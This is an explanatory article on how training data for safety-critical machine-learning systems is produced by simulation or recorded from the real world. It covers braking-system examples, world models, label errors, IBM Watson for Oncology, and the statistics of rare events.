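# Simulated and real-world training data for safety-critical systems: control, realism and the coverage of failures

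## Where training data comes from and what a safety-critical system needs from it

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. Examples include aircraft flight controls, train brakes, ventilators and collision-avoidance systems in cars. Such systems increasingly contain a learned component, which is software whose behaviour comes from examples, called training data, instead of rules written by a programmer. Engineers can record this data in the real world, where events are genuine but seldom dangerous, or produce it in a simulation, where the engineers decide what happens.

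To train a camera-based emergency braking system to recognise pedestrians, for example, engineers gather many images and label the position of each pedestrian in them. A training algorithm then adjusts a neural network's numerical parameters, often millions of them, to reduce the "loss", a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are on those images. The loss seldom reaches zero, and the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that even zero loss would not guarantee correct outputs on new images from the road.

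*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, a braking system of this kind that runs only in a simulator and has been published in full. When a radar detects an object ahead, the software calculates the time to collision. If that is under four seconds, the latest camera image goes to a network that decides whether the object is a pedestrian. A second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules reject impossible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the first network detects a pedestrian and both checks pass, the car brakes at full power.

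SMIRK can fail by missing a pedestrian or by braking for something that isn't a pedestrian (ghost braking). Borg and colleagues rate the missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but the driver can still brake in that case, whereas the driver has no chance to react to ghost braking. The training data therefore has to include examples of both pedestrians and things that aren't pedestrians.

The National Academies committee compared a common requirement for safety-critical systems, an error rate of 10⁻⁹ (99.9999999 percent correct), with the best accuracy at the end of 2024 on ImageNet, a standard test of naming the object in a photograph. That accuracy was 97.0 percent, which means an error rate thirty million times the required one. The comparison is rough, since it sets wrong labels on photographs beside failures of a whole engineered system, but no plausible adjustment closes a gap of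 that size. The committee concluded that existing learning methods cannot close it alone, and that designers must add safeguards such as radar or fault detection.

SMIRK's targets, for example, allow its recogniser to miss up to 7 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres. They also require that in 99 percent of sequences of five consecutive images (half a second of video), it miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one image. One missed frame need not be fatal, but a network can miss one kind of pedestrian in every frame and still have a good average. Frueh (2025), in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, cites the committee member Thomas Dietterich's point that machine-learning researchers have mostly cared about average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case.

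### Training data as a specification

An ordinary software component has a written specification that engineers can check line by line. Nobody knows how to write one that defines "this image contains a pedestrian" in terms of pixels. The National Academies committee says that the specification for a learned component is its set of training examples.

As a specification, training data is always incomplete, because nobody can collect every possible image. Safety therefore rests on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between known examples should get an answer between theirs. The data can also contain requirements that nobody intended. The National Academies committee cites a system for telling bears from dogs that had come to rely on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. The data also covers less than its users may think. In a drone race the committee describes, a learned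 controller beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but human champions easily outperformed it once the organisers changed the track a little.

Good data is still not sufficient. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use a traffic-sign detector for European cars to distinguish three causes of failure that look alike from outside. A Chinese sign is outside the operating domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. A rare European sign with only a handful of training images is a gap in the data. The detector may also fail on a sign it never learned because the training procedure was tuned for the best overall score. Adding more examples is the obvious remedy only for the rare sign.

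### Controlled or uncontrolled, real or synthetic

In *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) classify the processes that produce data in two ways. A process may be controlled, so that someone chooses which situations occur, or uncontrolled, so that the collector observes whatever happens. Either kind may run in the real world or in a synthetic environment. They give no examples of the four combinations, but other work does.

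SMIRK's training images are controlled and synthetic. Borg and colleagues took eight human figures from the simulator's catalogue and scripted 616 scenarios for each, or 4,928 in total. The figure crosses the road in 560 of the 616, from the left or the right, at one of four speeds, one of seven angles and one of ten distances. In the other 56, it walks along the road. Anyone with the scripts can reproduce the scenarios.

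*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of controlled, real data from a medical-imaging trial in which non-medical staff operate a scanner away from the hospital. The images come from a real machine, but the organisers choose the conditions. The equivalent for the braking camera would be a dummy pulled across a closed test track.

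Logs of ordinary driving are real but uncontrolled. *Lao Siji* (2026), a project to adapt the driving software openpilot, trains on 103,000 frames from logs of human drivers making their own trips, so the frames show whatever those drivers happened to encounter.

Training data can be both synthetic and uncontrolled, a combination people forget. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) notes that developers of physical systems typically run this training in a simulator to save time and resources. The developers build the simulated world, but the situations the program encounters there depend largely on its own actions, including its mistakes. They don't script each example, although they keep some control because they can always choose the starting point.

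Both simulated and real-world data can be controlled or uncontrolled. A simulator running ordinary traffic may produce as few near-collisions as a real road, while a test track can produce one every ten minutes with a real camera in real rain.

### Four properties of a dataset

Ashmore and colleagues ask four things of a dataset, and Borg and colleagues wrote SMIRK's data requirements under the same headings.

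Data is *relevant* to the extent that it matches the behaviour wanted in the intended operating domain. Even excellent photographs of German road signs are not relevant to a car for British roads. For SMIRK, relevant images show a road from a vehicle's viewpoint and are taken with the same kind of camera in the same position. They exclude heavy snow because the system's operating domain is clear daytime weather.

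Data is *complete* if its examples have a suitable spread across that domain, including combinations of features. SMIRK's requirements call for pedestrians at every pace from standing still to 15 km/h, at every angle, from 10 to 100 metres away, and both partly hidden and in full view. *PCICF* (2025) repeats a warning from an automotive safety standard that detection algorithms may ignore a skateboarder who moves faster than the pedestrians in the training data. The number of combinations to cover grows quickly. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a detector for 43 classes of road sign, at seven times of day and in seven kinds of weather, which makes 2,107 combinations even without partly hidden signs.

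*Balanced* concerns only the dataset itself, and means how many examples it has of each class or feature value. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure. Men made up 93.6 percent of its training data, although doctors would use the model for women too. A dataset that includes women can look complete on a checklist and still have too few of them.

*Accurate* covers measurement and labelling. Every box around a pedestrian in SMIRK's data must contain the whole person and exceed the smallest possible box by no more than 10 percent in any dimension. Some labels have no obvious right answer. Ashmore and colleagues give the example of a person walking astride a bicycle, who could be labelled a pedestrian or a cyclist. Labelling can have a large effect. In a study of retinal images that Hawkins and colleagues cite, the same model made 30 percent fewer errors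 when three specialists settled their disagreements by discussion instead of by majority vote.

### Four spaces of inputs

Data can only be complete relative to some set of inputs, and Ashmore and colleagues distinguish four such sets. The largest, *I*, contains every input the software can accept. For greyscale images of 256 by 256 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, *I* contains 256^65,536 images, a number with more than 157,000 digits, and nearly all of them look like static. The other three sets are subsets of *I*.

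The operating domain, *O*, contains the inputs that the component may receive in its intended use. The failure domain, *F*, contains those it may receive when something else in the system has broken. For example, a fly on the camera lens belongs in *O* because flies are part of the environment, while a cracked lens belongs in *F* because the crack is a fault in the system. The adversarial domain, *A*, contains inputs from an attacker, such as an image of a school bus with changes too small for a person to see that make a network mistake the bus for an ostrich.

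The braking camera may encounter any of these, but the training data for them has to come from different sources. Ordinary driving will supply images of flies. Few fleets will supply enough images taken through cracked lenses, and Ashmore and colleagues expect engineers to create most fault examples artificially, for reasons of cost, practicality and safety. Some faults may need no examples, because the software can withhold images from the network when the camera fails its built-in test. When Ashmore and colleagues wrote, measuring completeness for *O* and *A* and finding verifiable ways to generate examples for *F* were still open problems.

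### What control gains and what it costs

Engineers may want the braking camera to recognise a young child who runs out in front of a fast car, which Hawkins and colleagues give as an example of a case where gathering real data is impracticable. In a simulator, the scene takes a few lines of script. Control tends to favour completeness and balance because the engineers decide what the dataset contains. In SMIRK, every figure walks every path, so the spread over speeds, angles and distances can be calculated. Labelling takes almost no extra work, since the simulator records which pixels belong to the pedestrian.

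Simulated data is less relevant to real operation because any simulation differs somewhat from what the system would meet there, a difference called the fidelity gap. SMIRK's catalogue has eight people, who all move in straight lines at constant speed. The only child is a boy and the only road worker is a man. The objects that should not trigger braking are spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders. Borg and colleagues report as one of their main lessons that simulated data especially limits the validity of the negative examples. A network's ability to tell a man from a cylinder is little evidence that it can tell a man from a dog or a bin bag.

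Data sampled from the real world tends to be relevant. Ashmore and colleagues say that data from the planned system's own operation is relevant by definition, but that it is unlikely to supply all the data required. Dietterich complains in Frueh's article that training data is often a by-product of ordinary business, remote from the setting where the system will work. The trade-off is therefore only a tendency, and either kind of data can lack the strength expected of it.

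*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes a middle course in which developers build a statistical model of what can occur in the operating domain and how often, then draw training examples from it. This would let them control the data while keeping it tied to how often events occur in the real world. But someone still has to estimate those frequencies from real observations, and the estimates will be least certain for the rare events that matter most.

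### Training and testing, open and closed loop

The same sources can supply data for training a component and for testing it, but the two uses call for different examples. Hawkins and colleagues require three separate sets: development data for building the model, internal test data for the developers' own checks, and verification data. The developers never see the verification data, because if they knew which example a model failed on, they could always find another model that handles that example but still fails on similar ones. People who collect verification data should also try to make the model fail, using combinations that hardly ever appear in data from normal driving, such as fog, ice and an oncoming car on the wrong side of the road.

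Borg and colleagues divided their data by human figure. The network trained on two men and one woman, and the child and the construction worker appeared only in the verification data. This is a fairly demanding test of whether the network recognizes pedestrians in general or only the three figures it trained on. The test cannot reveal a flaw common to all eight figures, because the same simulator generated them all.

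Training and testing can each be open loop, where the component processes a fixed recording and its output changes nothing, or closed loop, where its actions affect its later inputs. SMIRK's training images are open loop, since the car never moves in the scripts that generated them. The tests of the whole system are closed loop, so when SMIRK brakes, the car slows and the next image differs.

The difference between a recording and the road matters more for a component that steers. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that drifts slightly off the centre of its lane. In a recording, the next frame puts the car back where the human driver was, but on the road the drift accumulates until the car leaves the drivable area. The training data holds few examples of recovering from drift because competent drivers rarely need to. *Planning-Oriented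 End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that an open-loop test can also mark down a safe manoeuvre because the human driver did something else.

Open-loop scores can still help predict closed-loop scores. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared scores on a four-second open-loop test with scores on closed-loop routes lasting several minutes and found a correlation of 0.90. It suggests that the remaining disagreement comes from a snowball effect, in which a deviation too small to matter in the four-second test makes the car miss a green light later in the route, and the delay causes further problems.

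A recording cannot respond to the car, so a closed loop, in which the car's actions affect what happens next, requires either a real road with real people on it or a simulator. The loop can also be partly closed, as in *DriveE2E* (2025), where the car under test receives simulated views that follow its own movements while the other vehicles repeat the paths of real vehicles. Their movements are realistic, but they do not brake or swerve for the car under test.

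## How simulated data is made and what its author controls

To make training data, a simulator needs a scene and a way to compute what a sensor would record there. The scene can come from artists' models, recordings of a real street or a neural network trained on video. If the system being trained reads descriptions instead of images, an expert can write the examples directly. The methods differ in how much the author has to specify, and the software's defaults, the recording or the network determine the rest.

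### Rendering in a game engine

A game engine is software that draws three-dimensional scenes and calculates how the objects in them move. Artists build the objects, known as assets, by defining their shapes and surface materials. An engineer then arranges the assets, sets them in motion, and adds lights and a virtual camera. For each pixel, the engine calculates which surface the camera would see and how much light that surface would reflect. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, runs on a game engine called Unreal Engine and has its own vehicles, buildings and roads at real-world scale, as Liu and David explain in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026).

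A simulated scene's author can set any property that has a parameter. *Curating Synthetic Data for Task-Specific Visual Perception* (Sinha, Kühn and Weinmann, 2026) describes such a scene as a program. The author gives a range for each property, and the software draws values from those ranges and renders the result as often as needed. As with SMIRK's images, the labels need no human annotation. They include some that annotators could not supply from a photograph, such as an object's precise position and orientation in three dimensions.

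A simulation engine reproduces only the variation that somebody modelled. Liu and David write that simulators tend to idealise details such as friction, air resistance, changes of light, sensor noise and sensor delay. Every new kind of object also needs a new asset, and detailed rendering takes a lot of computing.

Engineers can avoid some of the modelling by starting from a real image and simulating a single effect. Sinha and colleagues give the example of autochromes, early colour photographs whose green dye bleeds into the surrounding area. Hardly any plate survives in both a clean and a damaged state, so researchers wrote a formula for the bleeding and applied it to intact areas, which gave them matching clean and damaged images and an exact map of the damage. The same approach could supply images taken through cracked lenses, which few vehicle fleets collect, but it would produce only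 the kinds of crack that the formula describes.

### The European rail Data Factory

Deutsche Bahn and SNCF, the German and French railway operators, have used game-engine methods in R2DATO, a European project on automated trains. *Perform simulation with initial implementation of the Data Factory* (Neumaier, Garcia Olivares and colleagues, 2025) describes the first runs on the project's platform for producing training data. The engineers rebuilt part of a Hamburg suburban line in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim and added a model of a French train with three virtual cameras and a virtual lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. They were reproducing real footage from a winter afternoon, so they set the clock to 3 p.m. on the sixtieth day of the year, and the software positioned the sun to match.

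To choose obstacles, SNCF reviewed train drivers' accounts and incident reports, mainly from the Paris region. Its list includes fallen trees, broken overhead wires, a forklift truck and animals. The team also discussed a giraffe escaped from a zoo, reasoning that a detector should be able to notice any obstacle, however improbable. The first runs used a van, a shopping trolley, a rock and a stack of pallets. A train in Lower Saxony had hit a shopping trolley in October 2022.

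The simulator drew the box around each obstacle without a detection algorithm. Computing power was the main constraint. A 30-second run could produce 24 gigabytes of data, and full-resolution images slowed the simulation so much that the engineers kept less than a third of the pixels. For the same reason, none of the obstacles moved. The engineers also left rain and fog for later.

Neumaier and colleagues have shown that their platform runs and can put a chosen obstacle on a chosen piece of track. They call its output a reliable substitute for real-world data, but they list the comparison with real data as future work.

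### Counting the combinations

If the rail engineers vary eight factors, such as the type of obstacle, its distance, the weather and the time of day, and allow five settings for each, there are 5⁸, or 390,625, combinations. At the Data Factory's 30 seconds and 24 gigabytes per run, the full set would be 3,255 hours of simulated time and 9.4 million gigabytes of data.

Test engineers often settle for pairwise coverage, in which every setting of each factor appears at least once with every setting of every other factor. They assume that most failures need only two conditions to coincide, such as fog and a dark obstacle. With eight factors of five settings each, any two factors have 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of settings, and a case can contain only one of them, so the engineers need at least 25 cases. Pairwise coverage takes far fewer cases than testing every combination because each case also covers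 a pair of settings for each of the other 27 pairs of factors.

With eight factors of five settings each, 25 cases are slightly too few to cover every pair of settings from different factors. If they were enough, each pair would appear exactly once. Each of the eight settings in any given case would have to recur in four other cases, to be paired with the four remaining settings of another factor. No other case could share two settings with the given case, because that pair would then appear twice. The eight settings would therefore need 8 × 4 = 32 different cases, but only 24 are left. By the same count, 25 cases can cover every pair for at most six factors.

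Pairwise coverage also misses most combinations of three conditions. Any three factors have 125 combinations of settings, so a set of 40 cases contains at most 40 of them.

Neither the 390,625 runs nor the 25 vary a factor that the author did not list. If nobody thinks of wet leaves on the rails, every run will use the simulator's default of clean rails. Adding rail condition as a ninth factor would raise the total to 1,953,125 runs. Algorithms that search a simulator for failures usually vary only the listed factors too.

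### Reconstruction from recorded drives

A reconstruction is a three-dimensional copy of a real street through which a virtual camera can move. A car records the street with cameras, and often with lidar, and an algorithm builds the copy from the recording, so no artist has to model details such as shop signs or cracks in the pavement.

In 3D Gaussian splatting, a common technique, the copy consists of semi-transparent ellipsoids, often millions of them. Each has a position, a size along three axes, an orientation, an opacity and a colour that can vary with the viewing angle. The ellipsoids fade outward from their centres following a bell curve, or Gaussian. To draw an image, the software projects the ellipsoids onto the image plane as blurred patches, or splats, sorts them by distance and blends them from front to back.

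Suppose the nearest patch at some pixel has an opacity of 0.6. It contributes 60 percent of the pixel's colour and lets 40 percent through from behind. If the next patch has an opacity of 0.5, it contributes half of that remainder, or 20 percent, and the last 20 percent comes from further back. In general, if cᵢ and αᵢ are the colour and opacity of the i-th patch from the front, the colour of the pixel is the sum over all patches of

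cᵢ × αᵢ × (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αᵢ₋₁).

To build the copy, the algorithm starts with a rough cloud of points from lidar or from matching features between photographs. It draws the scene from each position where the real camera took an image, compares the drawing with that image, and adjusts the ellipsoids to reduce the difference. It splits ellipsoids where detail is missing and deletes any that have become almost invisible. The process resembles training a neural network, but the result describes only one street.

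The author can choose a new path for the virtual camera. If the software has fitted each vehicle separately, the author can also delete a car or move it to another lane. The geometry gives approximate distances without extra work, but the boxes around road users usually come from the original recording's labels, so they include any mistakes in those labels. Lighting is harder to change because the fitted colours contain the shadows and sunlight of the recorded day.

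The method breaks down where the recording has gaps. A car that drives past a parked van records only the side facing the road. If the simulated car turns into a driveway behind the van, its camera faces surfaces that the real car never recorded, and the image may show smears or holes. Waymo, the robotaxi company, says that purely reconstructive methods such as Gaussian splatting suffer these visual breakdowns when the simulated route differs too much from the recorded one. Waymo was promoting an alternative and didn't say how far the routes must differ, but its claim follows from how these methods fit a scene to recorded images.

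### Learned world models

Waymo's alternative is a world model, a neural network trained to generate a scene's appearance and what happens in it. Many such models produce video step by step. Given the previous images and the car's next action, the network generates the images that should follow, which become part of its next input. A world model can continue a scene in any direction, including behind the parked van, by generating what no camera recorded.

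The Waymo World Model, announced in February 2026, builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. Genie 3 was trained on a very large and varied set of videos, most of them unrelated to Waymo's cars. According to Waymo, companies in the industry usually train simulation models only on their own road data, which limits the models to the kinds of situations their vehicles have encountered. Waymo's demonstrations of its model include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex.

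General video contains no lidar data, but Waymo's cars depend on lidar as well as cameras. Waymo therefore gave the model further specialised training, called post-training, so that it produces matching camera images and lidar measurements for the company's sensors.

Engineers can steer the model in three ways, which differ in precision. They can change the car's driving actions and see what the model generates in response. For example, they might take a recorded drive in which the car gave way and ask whether it could safely have gone ahead. They can also change the scene layout, including the roads, the traffic lights, and the positions and behaviour of other road users. Finally, they can use language to change the weather or the time of day, or to describe an entire scene. A layout can fix the position of a truck, but if engineers write "foggy", the model determines how far ahead a driver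 can see.

The model can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded on the same road. Waymo says this gives the highest degree of realism, since the scene comes from actual footage. The model still infers the lidar data, because no lidar measured that road when the dashcam filmed it.

The type of control determines whether a generated scene comes with labels. When the author builds a scene from a layout, the layout records where each vehicle should be and can serve as a label if the network followed it. A scene generated from a sentence has no such record. Sinha and colleagues describe the same problem in factory inspection, where engineers used an image generator to paint defects onto photographs of undamaged parts. They produced 420 labelled images in about eight hours on a graphics processor. A second network had to outline each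 generated defect, which it did reliably for compact pits but not for thin, faint scratches.

A world model's output also tends to get worse as a scene goes on, because each small error becomes part of the input for the next step. Zeng and Dong (2026), in *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, list long-term drift and hallucination among the field's main unsolved problems. Waymo says longer simulations are harder to keep stable and has built a more efficient version of its model for them.

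A hole in a reconstruction shows the engineer that data is missing, whereas a world model fills the same gap with something plausible. Any plausible van may be good enough for training a network to recognise vans. But if the engineer is asking whether the car could safely have pulled out, and the model has invented an empty road behind the van, the answer may not hold for the real road.

### What vouches for the physics of an unrecorded scene

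A game engine simulates a skidding car with equations that an engineer can read and correct. A world model has only learned what skidding cars tend to look like, and its simulation of a robotaxi in a tornado can't be checked against a real recording because nobody has one.

In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who specialises in autonomous-vehicle safety, asks "Where's the ground truth?" when one AI feeds another. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, says that only testing can show whether a world model is good enough, and that developers are not testing enough.

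Waymo answered with its safety record, which it puts at ten times fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over 127 million miles. This is good evidence that the finished driving system is safe on the roads where it has operated, but weak evidence that the simulated tornado is realistic, since the car could be safe for many other reasons. Waabi, another developer, cited a "realism score" of 99.7 percent from tests that compare how its software drives in reality and in simulation. The score is direct evidence about the simulator, but every comparison needs a real drive, so it doesn't cover events that nobody can stage.

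Another approach is to handle the physics outside the image generator. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a Waymo simulator that keeps a compact record of objects and road features and uses generative models to turn that record into camera and lidar data. Waymo calls the result physically correct but publishes no measurements there to support the claim. It also says that no amount of simulation can replace the experience its cars gain from driving without a human at the wheel.

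Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) give a fuller public account of a similar design in *TeraSim-World*. Their software starts with a map of any chosen place and estimates traffic density from live traffic speeds. One model it can use assumes that speed falls linearly as density rises, so a road where cars move at half the speed they would reach on an empty road has half the density of one at a standstill. A traffic simulator then moves the cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Another module adds hazards, such as a driver running a red light, and uses real crash statistics to regulate how often they occur.

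The software then draws the lane markings and a plain box for each road user, as six cameras on the car would see them. NVIDIA's Cosmos-Drive, a video generator, turns these drawings into realistic video, guided by a written description of street-view photographs of the place. The generator determines what a car looks like but is meant to take its position from the box, which can also serve as the label. Someone still has to check that the traffic simulator moves cars realistically and that the road users in the video match their boxes.

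A generated path may be impossible to drive. Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner (2026), in *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving*, propose checks for networks that generate traffic scenarios, including one for whether a plausible-looking path stays within the limits of vehicle dynamics. *Toward Physically Consistent Driving Video World Models under Challenging Trajectories* (2026) presents PhyGenesis, a world model that explicitly accounts for whether a requested path is feasible, and reports that it is more physically consistent than earlier models, especially on difficult paths.

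Researchers can check a simulated event against physical laws without a real recording of it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) test generated videos of car crashes this way in *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models*. Their software estimates each vehicle's path and speed from the video. During the brief impact, the forces between the cars are so much larger than friction or air resistance that total momentum should stay nearly constant. Total kinetic energy can fall, since metal bends, but it cannot rise.

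Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 20 metres per second hits an identical stationary car, and a simulated video shows both sliding forward at 15 metres per second. Momentum has risen from 30,000 to 45,000 kilogram-metres per second, so Chen and colleagues' momentum error, the change divided by the initial momentum, is 0.5. Kinetic energy has risen from 300,000 to 337,500 joules, an error of 0.125. If the cars had locked together, they should have moved off at 10 metres per second, but a viewer might easily accept either speed.

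Chen and colleagues built their test set from 25,000 crashes simulated in CARLA and 12,000 real ones recorded on video. In their tests of leading world models, high visual quality often hid severe violations of physics. Their physical measures also matched people's judgements of realism better than the usual measures of image quality did. They left out generators that receive every vehicle's path in advance, because the input then determines the physics.

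The test can identify physically impossible crashes, but a crash that passes may still be unrealistic. A video may conserve momentum and still show a driver braking much earlier than real drivers do, or tyres gripping ice as if it were dry asphalt. The published solutions therefore address parts of the problem, and none of them confirms that a whole scene is realistic when nobody has recorded it.

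### Cases written by experts

Some systems take descriptions as input, so an expert can write both the example and its label. The expert controls everything in the example, but the label records the expert's opinion. Liu and David consider filling in data by hand the simplest way to make synthetic data, but object that it is informal, hard to repeat and usually lacking in variety.

IBM's Watson for Oncology is the best-known case in medicine. Doctors entered a patient's details, and the software showed its recommended treatment in green, alternatives in orange and treatments to avoid in red. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York agreed in 2012 to train it, and IBM began selling it a few years later.

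Reporters from STAT, a medical news site, watched part of the training while researching a 2017 investigation, which Scientific American reprinted as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Five IBM engineers and three cancer doctors went through situations in bladder cancer, including what to recommend when the disease had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The doctors had little evidence for any option, but the software required a colour for each, so they assigned one. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, openly called this "a very unapologetic bias" and argued that the hospital's long experience was the next best thing to clinical trials.

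STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) describes presentations from June and July 2017 by Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of IBM's health division. According to the presentations, Watson had trained on "synthetic" cases, meaning hypothetical patients, with one or two doctors providing the recommendations for each type of cancer. The number of cases ranged from 635 for lung cancer to 106 for ovarian cancer, and nobody had used statistics to decide how many were needed. In one example, Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab, a drug that carries a warning that it can cause fatal bleeding, for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding.

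Other outlets soon repeated the story, including Advisory Board in *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018), but they relied on STAT, so they do not confirm it independently. Memorial Sloan Kettering's own statement to STAT is better confirmation. The hospital said that Watson had started with historical patients in 2014 and that IBM had then judged synthetic cases more suitable. It also said it believed the bleeding patient was part of a system test and not a real person. STAT found no mention in the documents of harm to patients.

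IBM disputed the report, calling it "not an accurate or timely representation" (Morris, *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*, 2018). It told STAT that it had improved the software in response to clients' feedback and new evidence, and that 11 releases in the past year had added features including national treatment guidelines. In August 2018, John Kelly, an IBM senior vice president, published a broader defence, mainly in response to a *Wall Street Journal* article. He said that IBM's cancer tools had reached 84,000 patients and that research and doctors' feedback showed the tools improved decisions (Healthcare Innovation, *IBM pushes back on negative Watson Health stories*, 2018).

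These replies are about how good the product had become, and they could be true even if it had learned from hypothetical patients. They fit less well with IBM executives' earlier claims to customers that Watson's advice was based on data from real patients.

Memorial Sloan Kettering had a reasonable argument for inventing patients to train Watson. Standards of care in cancer change quickly, so old records show outdated treatments, whereas a doctor can write a case with today's best treatment. The labels may have been a more serious weakness. In the bladder-cancer training that STAT observed, the plan was to add real patients in later sessions, but even if they had replaced every hypothetical patient, Watson would still have learned which treatment the hospital's doctors preferred, not which patients survived.

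*Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 later studies, mostly from China and South Korea, that compared Watson's advice with the decisions of other doctors. Agreement ranged from 23.2 to 95.83 percent and was generally lower for older patients, for advanced disease and in places where the recommended treatments were hard to get. One would expect such a wide range from a system that applied one hospital's practices around the world. The range doesn't isolate the effect of the hypothetical cases, and agreement with local doctors doesn't prove that the advice was right.

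Written cases can be more systematic than Watson's were. *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool* proposes testing Watson with synthetic patients that cover every path through the Dutch guideline for colorectal cancer. The guideline supplies the correct answer, so the label no longer depends on the preferences of one or two doctors. The planners also asked clinicians which characteristics missing from the guideline influence decisions in practice, and included those too. For a continuous quantity such as age, they would use only a few values, for example one young, one average and one old, so the test would miss errors that occur only at ages in between.

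## How real-world data is sampled and why rare dangers are missing from it

Recordings of the real world include patients of every age and objects that no planner thought to list. But each kind of event appears in them roughly as often as it happens where the recording was made, so they contain very few examples of anything rare, including most dangers.

### Logging, triggers, searches and staged trials

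In continuous logging, a vehicle records its sensor data whenever it is in service, so the log consists mostly of ordinary trips on busy routes. Waymo notes that its cars' routes largely reflect where customers want to go. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, 89 percent of them in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area.

Nobody can watch that much video, and storing all of it is expensive. Many fleets therefore use triggers, which are rules that save the surrounding seconds of a recording when something unusual happens, such as hard braking, a jolt or a test driver taking over. Triggers capture only the near misses that the car or its driver detected. If the software fails to detect a cyclist and the car passes a few centimetres away without braking, the recording may not be saved.

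Software can also review the driving afterwards. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an automated "critic" that checks the millions of miles the fleet covers each week for undesirable driving, from traffic violations to uncomfortable braking. This lets engineers concentrate on the most complex cases.

Engineers can search stored logs for situations that nobody flagged at the time. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes such a search for a public Waymo dataset of unusual driving. Software had already labelled the road users in the recordings, and engineers wrote rules for finding categories such as construction zones, vehicles cutting in, and animals or furniture on the road. Using these rules and AI models that interpret images and text, they reduced 6,391,012 miles of driving to 6,888. Human reviewers then rejected about 70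 percent of what remained, leaving 0.03 percent of the original distance.

The reviewers saw only the situations that the automated search had kept, so they could remove false alarms but not recover what the search had missed. If the labelling software missed an object, a search rule that depended on that object's label could not find it. Many of the situations left after review are also more awkward than dangerous.

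Ashmore and colleagues ask for staged trials, such as those on a closed track, to have an experimental plan that justifies the conditions chosen. Staged trials suit known gaps in the data because the organisers can run more of whatever is scarce, but they are slow. A crew that resets a dummy pedestrian and runs a trial every ten minutes would complete 48 in an eight-hour day, and would need 103 days to stage each of SMIRK's 4,928 scripted scenarios once. The results also don't show how often the staged event happens on the road.

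### Labels and their errors

For object recognition, annotators usually draw a box around each object in an image and name it. The National Academies committee warns that missing or badly placed boxes and wrong names can each damage performance. Missing boxes are especially harmful in training because the algorithm normally treats everything outside the boxes as background. If the network correctly detects an unlabelled pedestrian, the algorithm counts that as an error and adjusts the network to make such detections less likely.

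In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), Penquitt, Klees and colleagues relabelled four widely used image collections. Annotators marked every object they could find in three rounds, other people drew boxes around the objects, and at least 11 people judged what each box contained. The new labels included 60 percent more objects than the originals in KITTI, a collection of German street scenes, but only 5 percent more in Cityscapes, another street collection.

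The KITTI figure exaggerates the problem because Penquitt and colleagues also counted objects in areas that KITTI's makers had deliberately left unlabelled. When they counted only objects at least 40 pixels tall on which their annotators largely agreed, the missing ones amounted to 2.4 percent of KITTI's original total. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) examined only KITTI's pedestrians and found at least 18 percent of the labels missing or inaccurate. Its semi-automated detection method missed up to 66 percent of the errors. The paper also found that careless relabelling can introduce more errors than it removes.

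The objects missing from the original labels were mostly small, partly hidden or close together. In street scenes, such an object may be a distant pedestrian or a child stepping out between parked cars, so the errors are concentrated where a braking system most needs early detection. Test sets have the same flaw. Penquitt and colleagues found that label quality strongly affected detectors' scores but hardly changed their ranking. A flawed test set may therefore identify the better of two detectors without showing how many people that detector misses.

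### The arithmetic of rarity

Suppose an event has a small probability *p* of happening in each mile, independently of other miles. Over *n* miles, the expected number of events is *np*. The chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is approximately exp(−*np*) because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

If the event happens once in a million miles, a fleet that drives one million miles will record one example on average but has a 37 percent chance of recording none. A fleet that drives ten million miles will record ten on average, and its chance of recording none is exp(−10), or about 1 in 22,000.

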